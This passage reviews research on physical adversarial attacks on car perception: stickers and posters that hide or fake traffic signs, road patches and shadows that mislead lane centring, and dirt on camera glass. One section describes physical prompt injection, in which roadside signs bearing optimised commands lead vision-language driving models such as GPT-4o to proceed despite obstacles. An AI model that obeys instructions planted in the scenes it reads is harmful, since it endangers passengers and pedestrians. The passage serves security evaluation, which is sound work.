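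The software lowers this total by repeatedly making small changes to the pixels, as with any adversarial example. Ji and colleagues train a second network to draw the pattern, but that network minimises the same total. To hide a sign from a detector, a tester replaces f with the detector's scores for the boxes it might draw around the sign.

Optimising this total only makes the right answer less likely. A tester who wants a particular wrong answer can reward that answer instead, as Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) did in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* when they tried to get stop signs classified as 45 mph limits. Their software also chose where to put the pattern. It first allowed changes anywhere on the sign, with a penalty that favoured compact areas, and kept the areas where the changes were strongest. It then designed the final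 pattern inside those areas. In the less noticeable version, another penalty kept the colours close to black, white and grey so that the pattern might pass for graffiti or dirt.

The averaging protects a pattern only against the conditions included in it. Pavlitska and colleagues printed their altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. One network had classified its altered sign as a 45 mph limit with 99.99% confidence on screen, but it never did so once the sign was printed. It may still have misclassified the printed sign in some other way, since the researchers counted only the intended error. A smaller network made the intended error every time with its printed sign.

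Many papers on sign attacks have tested their methods on that smaller network, which has about 0.7 million parameters and takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. Pavlitska and colleagues found that networks built specially for traffic signs, especially this one, were generally much easier to fool than general-purpose networks of comparable size. An attack's success rate on one of these standard sign networks therefore probably overstates how well it would work on other networks.

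Allowing conspicuous patterns didn't reliably help either. When the researchers dropped most of the penalties, the printed patterns' success rate rose from 0 to 100% on one network but only from 2.7% to 4.6% on another.

### Three published attacks against four production cars

These results all come from networks the researchers could inspect. For production cars, the best evidence on hiding attacks is still *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which a team mostly from the University of California, Irvine, presented at the 2025 NDSS security conference. The team collected all three published hiding attacks that had worked, when printed, on a model other than the one used to design them: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022).

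None of the three attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On the original test models, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with a published 63.5%, and the rebuilt FTE succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.8%. The rebuilt SIB succeeded more often than the original, at 84.5% compared with 60.5%. Poor replication is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

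The team computed each attack on two stand-in models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which are detectors with quite different designs. Two of the four cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to attack. Three attacks and two stand-ins made 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times at 5 mph. The cars displayed the signs correctly in all 15 runs with unaltered signs.

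| Attack | Stand-in model | Success on other models in the original paper | Functions defeated, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 1 |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 1 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs, both against stop-sign recognition on the car that the paper calls C2. No attack affected that car's speed-limit recognition. The attacks succeeded in 6.67% of the tests, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

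The gap is real, but the two averages measure slightly different things. The original papers mostly counted how often a research model erred on individual video frames, while the new study counted how often a car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The cars were from 2023 and 2024, newer than all three attacks, so their makers had time to respond to the published work. Three failed runs also can't rule out an attack that works some of the time.

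The ranking in the table may be more useful than the average for choosing test attacks. FTE had by far the best published record, including a reported success on an unnamed production car, but it failed everywhere, while RP2 worked despite having the worst record. Success also depended on the stand-in, as RP2 succeeded only when computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB only when computed on YOLO v5. Using at least two dissimilar stand-ins is therefore an easy improvement for an outside tester, who should also treat each kind of sign as a separate target.

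The team estimated that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This is too generous, because the figure counts all sales of five brands. The team tested at most one model from each, and a brand may use different cameras and software in different models.

### Cars that remember signs

One possible reason for so many failures is that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they have driven past it. In the team's experiment with parked cars, a one-second view was enough for those three to store a sign and its location. A tracker typically keeps an object for at most three seconds, so this memory is a separate function.

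Hiding a sign is harder when the car remembers the signs it detects. If the camera recognises the sign even briefly during the approach, the car stores it, and the sticker can't undo that. Memory makes appearing attacks easier, because one brief false detection is enough to put a sign on the display.

Suppose the car has ten separate chances to store a sign, and an attack has a 90% probability of working at each one, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to work all ten times, so it would succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An appearing attack has to work only once, so it would fail about once in ten billion approaches. Even with a 10% probability of working each time, an appearing attack would succeed in 65% of approaches.

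The team turned this idea into two measures that other researchers can calculate from ordinary frame-by-frame results. They divide the approach into n stretches of road and measure the success rate fᵢ in each. The number of chances to store the sign is k = d/(v·t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store one. Each stretch then contains k/n chances, which gives:

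Hiding success = f₁^(k/n) × f₂^(k/n) × … × fₙ^(k/n)

Appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(k/n) × (1 − f₂)^(k/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(k/n)

The hiding formula multiplies the rates for each stretch of the approach, so one weak stretch can ruin an attack whose average looks good. RP2 hid a printed stop sign from the model it was designed against in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average over the whole approach was 56.8%, which falls to 6.6% after accounting for memory.

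| Hiding attack | Design model, frame average | Design model, with memory | Six other models, frame average | Six other models, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The team calculated these figures for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The true storage time isn't known, but one second was enough in the parked-car experiment, so they averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The last column averages 12.6%, which is much closer to the 6.67% on the cars than the frame averages are.

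SIB's hiding attack did better than its appearing attack when judged by frames. But with memory included, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time on the design model and 64.2% on other models, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

These formulas assume that the chances are independent, but on a real road they aren't. Successive frames show the same sticker in the same light from nearly the same angle, so a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19. In the extreme case, all ten chances succeed or fail together, so hiding and appearing attacks each succeed 90% of the time. A real hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each moment should usually succeed between 35% and 90% of the time overall.

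The stickers kept the stop sign off C2's display throughout an approach of about 22 seconds, three times in a row. Either they were almost certain to work at every moment, or their success at one moment was closely correlated with their success at others.

Memory also can't fully explain the 28 failures. C1, the one car that didn't remember signs, resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. The only car the attacks fooled was C2, which did remember stop signs. Four cars are too few to prove much, but these results suggest that differences between the cars' detectors mattered at least as much as memory. The team presents memory only as a possible major factor.

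A slow test can greatly underestimate a hiding attack if the car remembers signs it has detected. If a car needs one second to store a sign, a 50-metre approach gives it about 22 chances at 5 mph and about four at 50 km/h. A sticker with a 90% success rate at each chance, independent of the others, would hide the sign for the whole approach 10% of the time in the slow test and 66% of the time at the higher speed.

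### Edge patches, universal stickers and generated posters

Since that study, researchers have tried to make altered signs less noticeable and the patterns easier to reuse. Ji and colleagues put their pattern only in a narrow ring around the sign's edge, leaving the number or symbol untouched, because drivers look at the middle. In digital images, the ring fooled four research classifiers 80 to 92% of the time at best. They then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone. The prints fooled the classifier used to design the pattern 78% of the time, and three others 43 to 52% of the time.

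Those photographs were taken from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, and the attack succeeded less often as the distance grew. The researchers also cropped each photograph to the sign before giving it to the classifier, so the test did not cover finding a sign in a street scene. All of this evidence comes from component-level tests of research models, and it does not show whether a thin ring on a full-size sign would still work at 30 metres.

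A pattern computed to fool a vehicle on one sign may not work on another. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) addresses this problem by searching for plain black or white stickers that cause a misreading when placed in the same position on any sign. The researchers added the stickers digitally to Street View images, which avoided altering real signs, and found that they consistently caused a research model to misread American signs. As with McAfee's tape, the sticker is simple, and the computation is used to choose its size and position. This test did not involve a production car either.

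The newer result that most deserves attention is an appearing attack that involves production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes posters that look like street art or an advertising logo but that a detector reports as a traffic sign. The posters were made with a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. As the model generates a picture, the attack software steers it with one score that rewards the picture when a detector reports the chosen sign and another that penalises it for resembling a genuine sign.

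Both scores mattered. Without the first, the success rate in digital tests fell below 1%. Without the second, it stayed above 80%, but the pictures tended to include readable words such as "STOP", so the attack was partly a picture of a stop sign.

In a road test on a sunny afternoon, the researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past 60-centimetre posters, ten times per scenario. Some posters represented a 5 km/h speed limit sign and others a children-crossing sign. A person in the back seat watched the car's display, and the team cleared the car's sign memory between runs. The display showed the false sign in 97% of runs.

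The method behind the 97% result is probably better than earlier ones. Older patterns worked mainly on the model used to design them. SIB's appearing attack, for example, scored 98.6% on its own model and under 7% on six of seven others, while the generated stop-sign posters averaged 82.7% across eight models. But much of the difference between 97% and 6.67% may come from the attack's goal. An appearing attack needs to succeed only briefly, because sign memory then retains the false sign.

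In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that the generated picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, so the posters fool cars far more often than people. An ordinary printed copy of a speed limit sign would presumably appear on the car's display as well, and an attacker wouldn't have to design it. A penetration tester should include one, because the car's maker needs to know whether the software accepts anything sign-like in an implausible place or has a weakness specific to the generated patterns.

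The 97% also refers only to the display. Ma and colleagues tested driving in a simulator with a research driving system. The simulated car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten trials, but did not stop in any trial of earlier attacks, whose patterns became detectable only at short range, too late to affect its decision. A production car might not brake, since many cars show signs to the driver without acting on them.

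### Written instructions to cars that can read

Some newer research systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text as output. In one such system, DriveLM, the model answers a series of questions about the scene ("Is there a pedestrian?") and then names an action, such as braking. A model that can read text in images may also follow instructions written on a roadside board. This is a physical form of prompt injection, which means placing commands in material that an AI system is supposed to analyse.

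*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs bearing written commands on street photographs in which a car waits at a crossing while pedestrians walk in front of it. It ran DriveLM with two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. The signs didn't always work. In one example, the model correctly chose to wait despite a sign reading "Proceed", but chose to proceed when the same word appeared in different colours.

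The researchers therefore automated the search. A second language model proposed short phrases and learned from the ones that failed, and an optimiser then tried combinations of phrase and colour on a set of photographs. On photographs not used in the search, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 82% of the time, up from 2% without a sign. InternVL2.5 gave it 51% of the time, up from 33% without a sign, so the sign had a much smaller effect on that model.

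The wording of the sign mattered somewhat more than its look. With GPT-4o, well-chosen phrases in plain black and white succeeded 66% of the time. Random phrases from the same list in optimised colours succeeded 58% of the time, and optimising both phrases and colours raised the rate to 84%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby might not understand the instructions to the car.

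Next, the researchers printed the signs and tested them on a small robot car with a second one blocking its way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o's command was to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the blocking car and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL2.5, the corresponding rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the object that carried the sign, but a blank board in the same place would have been a better control.

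Misleading text placed in real scenes seems to work less well outdoors. *Extended to Reality* (2026) describes tests in which people wrote such text on objects such as whiteboards and photographed them in an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood. Attacks succeeded least often in the outdoor scenes, at average rates of 43 to 50%. The target was a general-purpose model, not a driving system, but a car would also face sunlight and cluttered backgrounds.

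Vision-language models are also vulnerable to computed patterns. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested patterned posters on simulated bus shelters and motorway billboards against three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. Without access to the models' inner workings, their software made random changes to a poster, tracked how the models' answers shifted, and kept adjusting the pattern in the direction that made the attack more effective.

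Posters designed for one model were 73 to 91% as effective on another, where they produced the attacker's answer in 65 to 79% of frames. The researchers suggest that the models share weaknesses because they process images with similar components. If so, an outside tester is more likely to find a good stand-in for a car that uses such a model than for the four production cars in the NDSS study. The evidence so far comes only from a simulator.

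*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested models on edited photographs of real streets. An unprotected model turned right because of an irrelevant advertisement. In another scene, it was instructed to drive forward and did so despite a "Road Closed" sign. Removing all writing from the camera image would prevent the first mistake but make the second more likely. It would also leave the car unable to read the boards that road workers hold up to direct traffic.

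## Altering lane markings and the road surface

Many cars only display the traffic signs they detect, but a car with lane centring steers by the lane lines it detects. If its software mistakes another mark on the road for a lane line, the car can steer in response to it.

### From an image to the steering wheel

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a typical lane-centring system works. The software crops the camera image to the road ahead, and a neural network marks the points that appear to lie on lane lines. Another program fits a smooth curve through the points on each side. A controller then plots a path midway between the two curves and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. If a false mark shifts one curve by a metre, the path moves by half a metre.

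Finally, the steering motor turns towards the chosen angle, but no faster than a fixed limit, so an error in a single frame has almost no effect. Sato and colleagues calculated that at 45 mph even an extreme error would move the car by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrived. A false line therefore has to persist through many frames, while the car's movement keeps changing the view. If the car steers right, the camera sees more of the road to the right, and a pattern designed for the original view may stop working.

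Component-level results are therefore especially weak evidence about lane centring. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware. It cites earlier attacks that fooled a detector more than 70% of the time but could still leave the complete driving system unaffected.

A lane-detection network can detect a small mark as a line because real lane lines are often dashed, worn or partly hidden by traffic. To be useful, the network has to fill in the gaps, and it may also join a few scraps of tape into a line. A human driver would ignore the tape because the kerb, the other traffic and the layout of the junction all show where the lane goes.

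### How long the driver has

Suppose a false line turns a car 2 degrees away from the direction of its lane at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The car moves sideways at 20 × sin 2°, which is 0.7 m/s. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane, it has 0.9 metres of room on each side, so it reaches the edge of the lane in 1.3 seconds. For any car that starts in the centre, the time is the lane width minus the car width, divided by twice the sideways speed.

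| Heading error at 20 m/s | Sideways speed | Time to reach the line | Position after 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.17 m/s | 5.2 s | 0.46 m inside the line |
| 1° | 0.35 m/s | 2.6 s | 0.03 m inside the line |
| 2° | 0.70 m/s | 1.3 s | 0.85 m past the line |
| 3° | 1.05 m/s | 0.9 s | 1.72 m past the line |

The last column uses 2.5 seconds because Sato and colleagues give that as the average time a driver takes to react to a road hazard. By then, a car with a 2-degree error has almost half its width in the next lane. An alert driver with both hands on the wheel would probably react faster, since American highway designers use 2.5 seconds as a cautious allowance that covers most drivers. But even someone who reacted in one second would have only 20 centimetres left in which to turn the car back.

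The example also starts with the car pointing the wrong way. A car that starts straight and accelerates sideways at 1 m/s², as in a gentle bend, takes the same 1.3 seconds to reach the line. By then it is moving sideways almost twice as fast as the car in the example, so it will go further before the driver can correct it. A track test of lane centring needs clear tarmac on both sides of the lane, because the safety driver may not be able to keep the car inside it.

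### Stickers at a junction

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the best-known test of false lane lines on a production car. The researchers used a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. They had broken into the car's computer, so they could feed it altered images and see which lines it detected.

The researchers first tried to keep the car from detecting a real lane line. Heavy digital noise over the line worked, but fainter noise had almost no effect. On a real road, patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest change that worked. They suspected that the network was hard to fool this way because Tesla had trained it on many broken and covered lines.

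They then reasoned that such a network might also mistake other marks for lane lines. When they painted three tiny squares into a camera image, the software reported a lane line with high confidence. For the road test, they put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. The car, which was steering itself, treated the stickers as a continuation of one of its lane lines and drove into the oncoming lane.

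Tesla replied that the scenario was not realistic and that drivers should take over if the car fails to recognise lanes, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. Taking over helps only if the driver has time to act. The better reason for caution is that Keen Lab did not publish the car's speed or the number of runs for the junction test. The test shows that the error was possible on one car with 2018 software, but not how often it happened or whether a current Tesla would make it.

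### A patch that looks like a road repair

Keen Lab's stickers worked where the road had no painted lines. Sato and colleagues wanted to know whether lane centring could also fail between clear lines, where it is meant to work. They designed large patches that resembled dirty road repairs, with patterns in shades of grey. The real lane lines remained visible on the patches, and the patterns were always darker than the lines.

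Software computed each pattern, as it does for stickers on signs, but it also had to predict how the car would move. At each step it estimated the car's new position and redrew the patch as it would look from there before calculating the next change.

The researchers attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars. They took 40 ten-second recordings of real drives, half on motorways and half on local roads, and for each one designed a patch to push the car left and another to push it right, which made 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it moved the car 0.735 metres on a motorway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. Those distances were enough to take a typical American car out of its lane.

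The least visible patterns succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and the more visible ones in all of them, taking about 0.9 seconds on average. The average is short partly because half the scenarios required a shift of only 0.285 metres. In a preliminary version of the work, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), the fastest departure took 1.3 seconds.

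The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, so placing one would take much more work than placing a sticker. The researchers also tried shorter patches and compared them with two simpler methods. One used a pattern computed without predicting the car's movement, and the other used a plain white line painted across the same area in the most damaging position they could find.

| Length of altered road | Computed patch | Patch that ignores the car's movement | Plain white line |
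|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Short painted lines had very little effect when the real lines were visible, which suggests that Keen Lab's result depended heavily on the junction. But a long painted line worked in more than half the scenarios, and anyone with paint could make one.

All these percentages come from recorded video with the patch added digitally. There is less physical evidence. In one experiment, the researchers printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed a real OpenPilot camera at them from a tripod. The system's steering command was 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch and 24.5 degrees to the left with it, close to the 23.4 degrees they had predicted. The command stayed between 20 and 24 degrees left under 12 light levels from 15 to 1,210 lux. Even the brightest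 was below Euro NCAP's minimum for daylight tests, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the patch would perform on a sunny day.

In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions in each of two scenes. The researchers then installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at 28 mph along a lane with cardboard boxes beside it. They fed the false lane lines from the simulation directly into the software rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false lines and in none of the ten without them.

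The Camry's safety features didn't prevent any of these collisions. Lane departure warning didn't sound because it used the same false lines. Forward collision warning sounded in five runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. This shows that a car can follow false lane lines into an obstacle. However, cardboard boxes are a poor test of emergency braking, which carmakers design mainly to respond to vehicles and people.

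The study's main gap is that nobody drove a real car over a real patch. It also covered only OpenPilot. Patches designed for one version of OpenPilot's lane detector worked on versions with a different design 63% of the time on average, but the researchers could not say whether the patches would work on systems from Tesla or General Motors.

Human supervision may help less against adversarial road patches than against a more obvious hazard. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 15% said they would take over if they saw either of the two less visible kinds of patch 2.5 seconds before it took effect. They responded similarly to a clean road repair.

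### Shadows and posters on the road

More recent work has looked for changes that attract less attention. A strip of sunlight on a shaded road can resemble lane paint because both are brighter than the surface around them. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes shaped openings that cast line-like stripes of sunlight onto shaded road. Several types of lane detector mistook these stripes for lane markings. The researchers confirmed the effect in simulation, on a miniature road and in a field test on private ground.

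A shadow attack needs no paint and leaves nothing behind, but it works only when the sun is in the right place. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that such attacks depend heavily on the time and weather. Gaps in a fence or bridge railing can presumably cast similar stripes by accident, so a tester could also treat the stripes as a natural condition.

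The 2025 paper covers newer software that maps lane lines and road edges from camera images as the car drives. According to the paper, nobody had tried a physical attack on such systems before. The attack it describes used subtle interference at the roadside, so testers of such software should look beyond the lane itself.

A changed road surface can also make a car detect an obstacle that isn't there. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that lie flat on the road and look like part of it, but cause camera-based detectors to report an object. The danger is sudden braking, not a swerve. Gupta and Passerone report that the posters worked on several detectors and in different scenes.

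The posters' subtle colours helped disguise them against the road surface, but in physical trials, changes in lighting, printing errors and reflections could spoil these colours. An older, brightly coloured design was less affected. Wrinkles and partial covering usually only shifted the position of the false object. The researchers didn't test the posters in rain or at night, but expected them to work poorly in those conditions.

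### Wet, missing and conflicting lines

Some of the most useful measurements on production cars come from research on weather rather than security. Neumeister and Pape (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, tested five Level 2 cars on a closed track in Ohio for the US Federal Highway Administration. In the rain tests, a driver travelling at 45 mph steered towards the lane line at a sideways speed of 0.7 m/s, as in the calculation above, and then released the wheel.

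Three of the cars each made three runs through artificial rain on a wet road. They detected the lane lines in eight of the nine runs and warned of the lane departure in eight. One car accounted for both failures, which occurred in different runs. Another car had missed a departure on the dry road but caught all three in the rain, so the samples were too small to rank the cars. *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2022), the official summary, concludes that lane lines usually remained detectable despite rain and water on the pavement.

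The tests also show why baseline runs matter. Two cars that lost the lane on a curve while driving towards a low sun had also lost it on the same curve in the baseline runs, so glare may not have been the cause.

*Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, by Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, describes a later round of testing that included altered markings. In July 2020 the team drove two Level 2 cars at 45 mph, one with a single forward camera and the other with eight cameras. At night, glare from lamps reflecting off the wet road could cover the markings.

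| Markings and desired result | Car | Dry day | Wet day | Wet night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left line missing for over 100 feet; car stays in lane | One camera | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| | Eight cameras | 11 of 11 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| False brake marks leading out of the lane; car stays in lane | One camera | 8 of 8 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| | Eight cameras | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
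| Lines closing the lane; car moves into the next one | One camera | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| | Eight cameras | 0 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The team made the brake marks from black tape. Unlike in Keen Lab's sticker test, lane lines were also visible, and neither car followed the tape. But the eight-camera car wavered by less than a foot in all nine runs on the wet night.

Both cars handled the missing line by following the solid line on the other side. The only failure was on the wet night, when the single-camera car switched off its steering, asked for driver input and drifted left at about 2 feet (0.6 metres) per second. The researchers estimated that it would have left the road in less than a second if the test driver had not intervened. The car correctly detected that it needed driver input, but its request left the driver very little time to respond.

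The lane closure gave the strangest results. In dry daylight, the eight-camera car crossed the closing line by more than five feet in all ten runs. On the wet road, it crossed the line only slightly before changing lanes by day, and changed lanes perfectly in every run at night. The single-camera car did best on the wet road by day. Day and night runs had to be in separate sessions, so factors other than water, such as the direction of the light, may explain part of these differences.

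In another test, barrels guided traffic across a solid line, as they often do at roadworks. The single-camera car did not detect the barrels in any of its 37 runs, and the driver had to intervene to stop it hitting them. The eight-camera car detected them every time but got through in only 22 of 39 runs, and in none of the nine on the wet night. A test with conflicting markings should therefore record what the car detected separately from what it did.

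### Snow that looks like a line

Snow can hide real lane lines and create false ones. In Neumeister and Pape's tests, one car's display never showed that it had detected lane lines on a clear road. After the team covered the lines with snow, the display showed lane lines in four of seven runs. The researchers believed that the edge of the snow contrasted with the road more strongly than the paint did. The car still left its lane in all seven runs, while another car stayed in its lane in six of seven.

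In early 2021, Boyapati and colleagues tested a Level 2 car with eight cameras on snowy roads. When snow with tyre ruts covered the markings, the steering assistance did not engage in any of the seven runs, which is a safe result. But when the car entered a junction from a cleared road with the assistance already on, a ridge of snow beyond the junction misled the system, and the car drifted into a neighbouring lane in all seven runs. This resembles the Keen Lab test, although the snow was not designed to fool the car.

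The team also tested a prototype Level 3 car, which located itself by comparing lidar data with a detailed stored map. On the rutted snow, it stayed in its lane in six of seven runs. In the seventh, it calculated that it was more than 80 feet from its planned path when it was only about five feet away. Painted marks should have less effect on a car that steers by a stored map, so a tester would need to look for changes to the surroundings that make it misjudge its position.

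## Mud, water, tape and scratches in front of the camera

An attacker can also mislead a car by interfering with the glass in front of its camera instead of altering the road. The interference travels with the car and can affect the camera's view of every sign, lane line and obstacle on the journey. Insects, grit and road salt do something similar in ordinary driving when they land on the same few square centimetres of windscreen.

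### Why a speck near the lens leaves no shape

A forward camera focuses on objects many metres away, so anything on the windscreen is far out of focus. A squashed fly appears in the picture as a broad, soft patch slightly darker than its surroundings, or doesn't appear at all.

Suppose the lens has an opening 3 millimetres wide and sits 5 centimetres behind the dirty glass. Light from a distant stop sign crosses the glass as a bundle of nearly parallel rays about 3 millimetres wide. An opaque speck 1 millimetre across can block at most a ninth of that bundle, because area depends on the square of the width. The rest still forms a sharp image of the sign, at most about 11% dimmer. The speck's shadow spreads over 4.6 degrees of the view, more than three times the apparent width of a 75-centimetre sign at 30 metres.

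A 5-millimetre lump of mud is wider than the bundle, so it can block all the light from some directions. With the same lens, it leaves a completely dark patch 2.3 degrees wide, surrounded by a gradual shadow. A car 1.8 metres wide fits inside the dark patch beyond 45 metres.

A roadside sign drifts outwards in the picture as the car approaches, so it will usually emerge from behind the lump. A stationary car straight ahead stays in almost the same part of the picture as it grows larger, so a lump in line with it can hide it until it is too big to fit behind the dark patch. The lump is therefore a more serious problem for emergency braking than for reading signs.

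Blocking is only one of the ways in which material on the glass can change the picture.

| What the material does to light | Typical causes | Change in the picture | Likely effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks it | Thick mud, insects, opaque tape | Dark, blurred patches | Objects in those directions fade or vanish |
| Scatters it | Dust, fine scratches, haze, translucent tape | Stray light spreads over the scene | Faint and distant objects disappear first |
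| Tints it | Dark film, yellowed coatings | Less light, sometimes with altered colours | Little effect by day, more noise or motion blur at night |
| Refracts it (bends it) | Water drops, tree sap, uneven coatings | Light arrives from the wrong direction | Edges warp, or an object appears in the wrong place |

Scattering can do a lot of harm on glass that looks fairly clean. A detector finds a sign or lane line largely by its contrast, which is the difference between its bright and dark parts divided by their sum. Let the bright part have brightness a and the dark part b. If the glass passes a fraction t of the light and adds an amount v of stray light everywhere, the contrast becomes:

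t(a − b) / [t(a + b) + 2v]

White letters with a brightness of 100 on a red background with a brightness of 20 have a contrast of 80/120, or 0.67, through clean glass. A tint that halves the light leaves 50 and 10, so the contrast is still 0.67, and the camera can make up for the loss with a longer exposure. A haze that passes 80% of the light and adds 40 units of stray light reduces the contrast to 0.36. A longer exposure doesn't help, because it brightens the stray light as well. Software can stretch the contrast, but this also amplifies the noise. A low sun greatly increases the stray light, so a scratched windscreen that causes no trouble at noon may cause a failure in the evening.

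A water drop on the windscreen acts as a small, strong lens. It gathers light from a wide part of the scene and focuses it a few millimetres behind the glass, well in front of the camera, so the camera records a blurred mixture of road, sky and traffic where the drop is. Part of a lane line may vanish or seem to bend, while the area around it stays clear.

Lidar light must also pass through the dirt twice, on the way out and on the way back, so a film that passes 70% of the laser light leaves 49% of the echo. For a target broad enough to catch the whole beam, the echo weakens with the square of the distance, so this film cuts a 100-metre range to about 70 metres. The tester should measure the film at the laser's own wavelength, which is usually infrared, because a coating that looks dark may let infrared light through.

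Industry and academic engineers disagree about how well lidar copes with water. In *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022), a trade-magazine feature, an executive at the lidar maker Ouster argued that droplets on the sensor do not obscure its signal, partly because its opening is wide. Valentina Donzella of the University of Warwick, whose group tested lidar in simulated rain, said that rain shortened its range and drops produced false echoes. Both may be right, since a wide opening can receive light from around a drop on the cover, but drops in the air still interfere. Phil Magney of the testing firm VSI Labs told Grant that lidar also cannot work from behind a windscreen with ultraviolet protection, so the car's wipers don't keep it clean.

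### Worn and coated glass

The most systematic work on damaged optics is the Virginia Tech study for the American road-safety regulator, in which Stowe and colleagues examined how aging affects cars' driver assistance. The average car on American roads was 12.1 years old in 2021, and over that time sensors may suffer wear that ordinary durability tests don't reproduce. They therefore focused on lasting damage that accumulates, such as scratches, tree sap and tar, and left out dirt that rain would wash off.

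For cameras and lidar, they prepared acrylic plates with five kinds of degradation, each at low, medium and high severity:

- Sandblasting, in a set pattern, imitated heavy pitting and scratching.
- Silicone sealant imitated tree sap.
- Tinted samples reduced or coloured the light, and the researchers measured how much light passed at each wavelength.
- Shellac, a natural varnish, added a coating.
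- "Offgas" samples represented haze of the kind that vapours from plastics can leave on glass.

In the first stage, which used static samples, they also compared the bare base materials with unmodified car parts, including windscreen glass. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake the effect of the acrylic for that of the scratches.

In the second stage, a moving vehicle carried two cameras, four lidars and five radars on a frame. It approached a target vehicle or wove between lanes behind it, at two speeds, while satellite positioning recorded both vehicles' actual positions. All the sensors recorded at once, so they faced the same target and movements. One of the main measures for the camera that reported objects was the greatest distance at which it detected the target.

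Degradations that blocked light, such as heavy sandblasting, weakened the response of both cameras and lidar. The sealant was less harmful because it mostly redirected light, and it may sometimes have strengthened the lidar echo by acting as a lens. This is consistent with optics, but the effect depends on the shape of the blob, so the result doesn't establish that sap is harmless in general.

Some degraded sensors also gave steadier measurements than clean ones. Stowe and colleagues think the damage filtered out weak signals and left only those from the most prominent parts of the target vehicle. A tester who measured only the scatter in the reported position would have recorded the damage as an improvement. Testers also need to report the number of echoes and the detection range, because a pedestrian in dark clothes may return only weak signals.

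The final stage tested complete production cars. For lane detection, the researchers placed degraded samples in front of the cameras of two cars and filmed the instrument cluster. They scored whether the display showed each lane line and whether the car warned when it drifted over one, then calculated how much of the time each car was right and wrong under each degradation. This is a sensible method for an outside tester, who can't read the car's internal data.

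The method works best on a stretch of road where the car detects both lines nearly every time through clean glass. If the car often misses a line even through clean glass, a slightly worse score behind a scratched plate could come from the scratches, the light or a small difference in steering.

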